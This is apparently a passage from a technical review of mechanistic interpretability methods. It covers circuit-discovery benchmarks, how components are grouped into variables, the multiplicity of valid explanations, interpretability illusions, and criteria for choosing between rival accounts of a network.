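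| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Attribution patching | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Tan and colleagues' trained predictor | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| PGExplainer, adapted from another field | 0.887 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
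| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

(The AUROC of the trained predictor comes from a different configuration than its other scores.)

A method can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still make many errors, because few edges belong to a circuit (5.7 per cent in the median case). Suppose 57 of 1,000 edges are in the circuit, and a method's top 114 edges alternate between correct and wrong ones. Its AUROC is about 0.97, yet about half of its first 57 choices are wrong. The ranking of the methods also depends on how the curve is drawn. When Tan and colleagues computed AUROC from ten fixed circuit sizes instead of every possible threshold, attribution patching with averaged gradients moved ahead of ACDC.

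The edge version of subnetwork probing preserves behaviour almost as well as ACDC, but typically half of the edges it picks are wrong. Researchers who had only the behaviour score, as they do for real language models, would rate the two methods about equally.

### Finding the components and grouping them

These benchmarks score whether a method finds the right components and edges, not whether it sorts the components into the right variables. Suppose components a, b and c carry one variable, and d and e carry another. A method that finds this circuit perfectly would get full marks on a circuit-discovery benchmark, even if it then grouped a with b, and c with d and e. That grouping keeps only two of the four pairs that belong together (a–b and d–e) and adds two that don't (c–d and c–e).

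InterpBench can hardly test grouping. In its networks based on RASP programs, each part of the algorithm is assigned to one head or one MLP layer, so every correct group has a single member. The indirect-object network is an exception, because Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to a whole layer. Many circuits are also too small to allow much choice of grouping. In 8 of the 25 networks that Tan and colleagues used for training, the circuit has at most three edges.

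Methods that recover whole programs come closer to testing variables, because researchers could compare the variables in a recovered program with the original ones. Tan and colleagues describe two examples. Thurnherr and Riesen trained a model to reconstruct RASP programs from Tracr's weights, and Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs, then used interventions to isolate a shorter program that was sufficient. Neither method groups features, so success with either would provide little evidence about supernodes.

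None of this work scores supernodes or learned partitions against a known program. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks in which each variable has a subspace instead of a whole head, which would make it possible to test distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders. The same training could support a benchmark for grouping, because Π(V) can contain any number of components. Such a benchmark would need:

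- Networks in which several components share a variable, and some components carry parts of two. For example, `is_x` could be spread over three heads, one of which also carries another variable.
- A record of which activations stand for which value, as well as of which components belong to which variable.
- Pairs of programs with the same output and different variables. One program could compute the running fraction by averaging `is_x`, and another could count the "x" tokens so far and divide by the position. A method that guesses the algorithm from the task would return the same groups for both, so it would be wrong at least once.
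- Two scores for each grouping: its agreement with the correct partition, for example by the adjusted Rand index, and the accuracy of interchange interventions on each group for new pairs of inputs.
- Simple baselines, such as random groups of the same sizes, one group for each layer, and a single group for everything.

The two scores can disagree. If a method leaves out one of three heads that carry `is_x`, its partition could still agree closely with the correct one, but a swap would change only two of the heads and leave the old value in the third.

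Of the three automatic pipelines, ADAG would be the easiest to test this way, because it needs a language model only to name its clusters. The other two rely on English text, and a network that only counts letters or sorts numbers would provide little they could use. Testing them would require a known circuit inside a network that also handles ordinary language, but Gupta and colleagues' networks each perform only one task. The researchers left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because networks this small have too few features.

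## Are the groups in the model or in the researcher's account of it?

Gupta and colleagues' networks have a correct grouping because training imposed it. A language model trained on ordinary text doesn't come with a correct grouping, and it may not have a single one. The analyst chooses the prompt, which aspect of each feature counts, how many groups to make and what to call them. A second analyst who chose differently could draw a different diagram of the same computation.

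Differences in grouping are often harmless. ADAG puts Dallas and Texas in one cluster and the hand-made diagrams separate them, but both can be right at different levels of detail. Accounts that contradict each other and still pass the same tests are more worrying. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same method but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If the usual tests accept many incompatible explanations, passing them is weak evidence that a group belongs to the model.

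### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They searched it from both directions, as researchers do with larger models.

The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept the 85 that still got every answer right. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Some neurons can be read in more than one way. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It computes OR if only 0 counts as "off", and AND if only 2 counts as "on". A reading of a whole circuit is valid if each neuron's activations separate cleanly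 into off and on and the gates fit together from input to output. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

Researchers started with two logical formulas for XOR as candidate algorithms and tested every group of neurons as a possible location for each intermediate gate. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

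Larger networks had more explanations. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 circuit readings and 8 mappings. With five, it had 910,000 readings and 3,700 mappings. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that keep most of the network. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

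These counts are less alarming than they look, for two reasons. The definition of incompatibility is strict, so two circuits that run the same gates through different spare neurons count as incompatible. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so there is little data to rule out explanations. The number of explanations fell when the networks had to compute several gates at once, but it stopped falling at about four gates. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which should exclude more explanations, but it also has far more components to build them from. At least some of the problem remains in language models, since Bayat Makou and colleagues' searches on the same kind of prompt often returned quite different circuits.

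### Matching any algorithm to any network

The XOR mappings assign whole neurons to gates. Distributed alignment search is more flexible because it rotates the activations first. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

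1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

They argue that real language models nearly meet the second and third assumptions, and prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

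The proof constructs new coordinates for each layer in turn. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own coordinate, and the spare coordinates keep the information that later steps need. This is possible because the activations identify the input, and the input determines the value of every variable.

The hard part is the swaps, which combine coordinates from two inputs. Take the network that adds three numbers, with a base input of (1, 2, 3), a source input of (4, 5, 6), and S = a + b as the variable. After the swap, the coordinates stand for "S is 9, and everything else comes from (1, 2, 3)", so the output should be 12. If no real input has these coordinates, the map can translate them back into any unused activations. The third assumption guarantees that some activations make the network output 12, so the map can use those. Repeating this for every swap gives perfect accuracy even if the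 network never adds a and b, because the map works like a lookup table. A rotation can't do this because it can't place each point separately.

Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't show whether such a map could be learned from data. So they tried to learn one, using a reversible neural network as the map. In one task, a small network sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, which seemed to locate the two comparisons in the earlier layers. With the more flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so the results no longer pointed to particular layers. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached more than 80 per cent accuracy, although the task has only two possible answers.

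They repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The variable was the order of the names, which determines whether the first or the second is the right answer. The flexible map achieved perfect accuracy on untrained versions of every model. It could also match the algorithm, though less well, to the two smallest models after training, even though they never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent at every step, including the earlier ones. The scores of rotations roughly followed the model's own ability and approached 100 per cent only at the end of training.

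An untrained model can't contain the algorithm in any useful sense, so the map must be supplying it. The map is itself a trained network with enough capacity to solve the task. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that rotations may also learn part of the task.

Two of their results show limits to this. When none of the names in the test prompts had appeared in the training prompts, the flexible map scored poorly on the indirect-object task. In the equality task, every map scored about 50 per cent for an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable, although a perfect map should exist. They suspect their map was too small to match it.

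Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but a match is uninformative if they allow any map, and there is no principle for choosing a limit in between. Earlier research on probes never settled the same trade-off between a classifier's complexity and its accuracy. Running the nonlinear methods from Arad and colleagues' competition on untrained models would show how much of the methods' gain the maps can produce alone.

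### Wrong groups that pass

Restricting the map to rotations doesn't remove the problem entirely. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping the value along a single direction can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't use that direction. They illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The second unit is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, but the second would affect it if its value changed.

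With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The source is 4 higher on the first unit and the same on the second. Swapping only the direction that points equally along these two units splits the difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit would give the same output, but here that unit hasn't changed. The output changed because the swap used information from the first unit to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

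Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the position of the names in the MLP neurons of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this layer. Its 3,072 neurons write only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of the direction that lies in these dimensions, called the null part. The table also shows a direction they found in the residual stream after the same layer. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the model scores the wrong name higher on average, which is the aim of the swap.

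| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than swapping the whole layer did, and most of the effect depended on a part of that direction that can't influence anything by itself. The residual-stream direction passed the same check. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to exist in most MLP layers between two communicating components, and they find it implausible that all of those layers represent the variable.

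Wu and colleagues defended alignment search in a 2024 reply. According to Sutter and colleagues, the reply's argument is that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that they depend on the definition of causality. Méloux and colleagues emphasize another of its points, that the directions still let researchers predict and control the model's output.

Both sides can be right because they defend different claims. The 46.7 per cent supports the claim that changing a direction shifts the model's answer, but the drop to 13.5 per cent counts heavily against the claim that the model uses this direction on ordinary prompts. The toy network complicates this because the distinction there between misleading and faithful directions depends on the coordinates, and a suitable rotation of the hidden units puts the misleading direction in place of the faithful one. Makelov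 and colleagues argue that the misleading direction can't be defended this way in GPT-2, because the rotation would have to mix the MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream. Their argument relies on treating the boundaries between parts of the architecture as real, but a supernode that spans many layers crosses those boundaries.

Labels can also score well for features that training did not produce. According to Birardi and Paulo, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders can get similar scores on transformers with random weights and on trained ones, both for how interpretable their features are and for how well they reconstruct activations. This is likely because text has a lot of structure, some of which is preserved even by random weights. A feature can respond to the word "Texas" if the model distinguishes tokens, even if the model has learned nothing about Texas.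 The same doubt applies to the detection scores of Patel and colleagues' supernodes. Their comparison with random groups shows that the labels fit these groups better than arbitrary ones, but it doesn't show that training produced the groups.

### What makes one account better than another

One response is to stop expecting a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good if it predicts behaviour, allows control or helps with a decision. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent, since they use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. On this view, a supernode diagram is a hypothesis. An experiment can decide between two diagrams that predict different results, but if they predict the same results for every experiment that matters, the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

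Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop this into an answer to Sutter and colleagues. They accept the theorem and hold that a network does implement any algorithm that matches it under some reversible map, because the map guarantees control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that many of these claims of implementation, though true, explain very little.

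They illustrate this with the two pairs of objects. The natural algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair and checks whether the two results agree. Imagine a system with two internal variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for the final answer, which it computes directly from all four objects. It never compares the second pair separately. A reversible map can still recover that comparison, because the second pair matches exactly when the system's two variables agree. The system therefore implements the natural algorithm. But to change only the first comparison, an experimenter would have to replace the rule for the final answer with one that depends only on the second pair. That is a strange operation, and few people would say that the system works by the natural algorithm.

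For Geiger and colleagues, the difference is whether a description holds in new cases. Researchers usually want to know what a network will do on untried inputs, after more training, or on a task whose limits nobody has defined, rather than to explain one fixed set of its answers. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by comparing the two items in each pair, the same method should work for arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. When a description fits the observed answers through a contrived map, there is no reason to expect it to extend to new cases in this way.

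Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables using only linear maps and used those variables to predict how a model would do on variants of a task. One task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variants change the currency. The model tended to be right when it had matched the new input to the algorithm it already used. Geiger and colleagues also say they know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly. This is a reason to start with linear maps, but it doesn't prove that they are enough.

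The same paper borrows three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. Researchers often test supernodes for the first two conditions but seldom for the third. If a "Texas" group represents Texas, it should sometimes be active when the city is not in Texas, and the model should then tend to name the wrong capital. An experimenter can force such a case by activating the group, but it would be better evidence to find cases that occur naturally and predict the model's errors from them.

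Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a longer list of criteria, taken from the philosophy of science. They start from a real conflict, in which Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published apparently valid explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task, and the two mechanisms contradict each other. To choose between rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to three virtues:

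- Simplicity, which they measure by the number of entities, the length of the description or the shortest program that generates it.
- Fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to data that were not available when someone devised it.
- Being hard to vary, which means that small changes to the explanation make it worse.

They define the last of these with the function

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

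where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this value. Suppose an explanation takes 20 bits to state and gives ten observations a probability of one half each. With logarithms to base 2, its value is −10 − 20 = −30. An exception that predicts one of the observations perfectly raises the first term to −9, but if it takes 6 bits to state, the value falls to −35, so the exception isn't worth adding.

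Most supernode diagrams would probably score badly on this measure. If an analyst can move a feature between groups and every reported intervention still gives the same result, the measure's value doesn't favour either grouping. The measure also leaves the researcher some freedom, because k depends on the language of the description, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that different kinds of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Fruitfulness leaves less freedom, and it is close to the test that Geiger and colleagues propose.

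### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

If two descriptions differ, it helps to know whether they differ in substance or only in wording. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if any model that fits one also fits the other. This lets them test whether two models share an interpretation without writing that interpretation down.

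They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. They then measure how well a linear function can translate one model's activations into another's. If two models work in the same way, a model should be no closer to its own variants than to the other model. Each of n rounds makes two such comparisons, one for each model. If s is the number in which a model is closer to its own variant, the score is

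1 − |s/n − 1|.

With ten rounds, a score of 1 means that the model's own variant was closer in ten of the 20 comparisons, the number expected by chance. If its own variant was closer in all 20, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and trained 100 networks from each with Gupta and colleagues' method. Networks from the same program had high scores. The average was 0.43 between networks from different sorting programs, and 0.01 between networks from sorting and counting programs. On the indirect-object task, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models.

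That agreement is encouraging because the score doesn't use anyone's labels for the heads. But it depends on choices questioned in this debate. The researchers need a circuit before they can decide which components are outside it, and a different valid circuit could give different variants. They compare activations linearly, so they could miss models that store the same variables in different nonlinear ways. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail, because equivalence breaks down without one. A high score can show that two models work alike at that level, but not that the level is the right one.

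### Which groupings have passed which tests

Four tests help to distinguish a group that the model uses from one that exists only in the researcher's description. Each test rules out a different alternative explanation for why a grouping appears to succeed.

Testing predictions on unseen inputs guards against groups that fit only the examples used to find them, provided the new inputs differ in a way that matters. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map passed on new prompts with familiar names but failed on prompts with new names. For the same reason, researchers should fix any free settings before the test. Birardi and Paulo found that the best combination of supernodes to swap depends mostly on the target state and is often the same for many source states, so they could choose it on some source states and measure success on the others.

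Matched controls show what an arbitrary group of the same size would achieve. The control for a supernode is a set of random features from the same layers, and the control for a learned alignment map is the whole procedure run on an untrained model.

When independent analysts or methods find the same groups, the grouping is less likely to reflect one person's preferences. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share an assumption, for example if they all start from the same transcoder.

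A group that reappears with different transcoders is less likely to depend on how one of them happened to divide up the model's concepts. Researchers can test this by retraining the transcoder with a different size or random starting point, then grouping again. Groups of attention heads don't need this test because the heads are fixed parts of the model.

The table applies these tests to published groupings. A dash marks a gap in the evidence.

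| Grouping | Unseen inputs | Matched controls | Independent methods | Other dictionary or seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of attention heads | Mostly passed, some with broader labels | Name movers copy names far more often than average heads | An analysis of the weights alone also finds the name movers | Not needed |
| Hand-made "Texas" supernode, Gemma-2-2B | Worked in swaps from 38 of 49 other states | The random control never worked | Automatic group did as well, with far more features | – |
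| Probe-prompting supernodes | Groups mostly stable for capitals, often not for books | Clear lead for states and books, uncertain for paintings | – | – |
| Variables found with rotations | Passed to varying degrees on private test data | Scores on Pythia-410M rose as the model learned the task | – | – |
| Clusters of weight subcomponents | – | – | – | Average match of 0.32 between two runs |

The clusters in the last row did badly on this test, but supernodes have not been put through it. The nearest evidence is about their member features. Features of transcoders trained in the usual way agreed better between two runs than the clusters did. A supernode could be more stable than its members if two transcoders split the same concept differently and grouping recombines the pieces. It could also be less stable if the analyst's choices add further differences. To find out, researchers could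 build supernodes for the same prompts from two transcoders, then check whether matching groups are active on the same texts and have the same effects when swapped.

Analysts have not always agreed. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues gave contradictory explanations. There is more agreement about addition. The teams that studied it through neurons, transcoder features and directions in the activations all found that models combine several partial results, although they disagree about which units hold these results.
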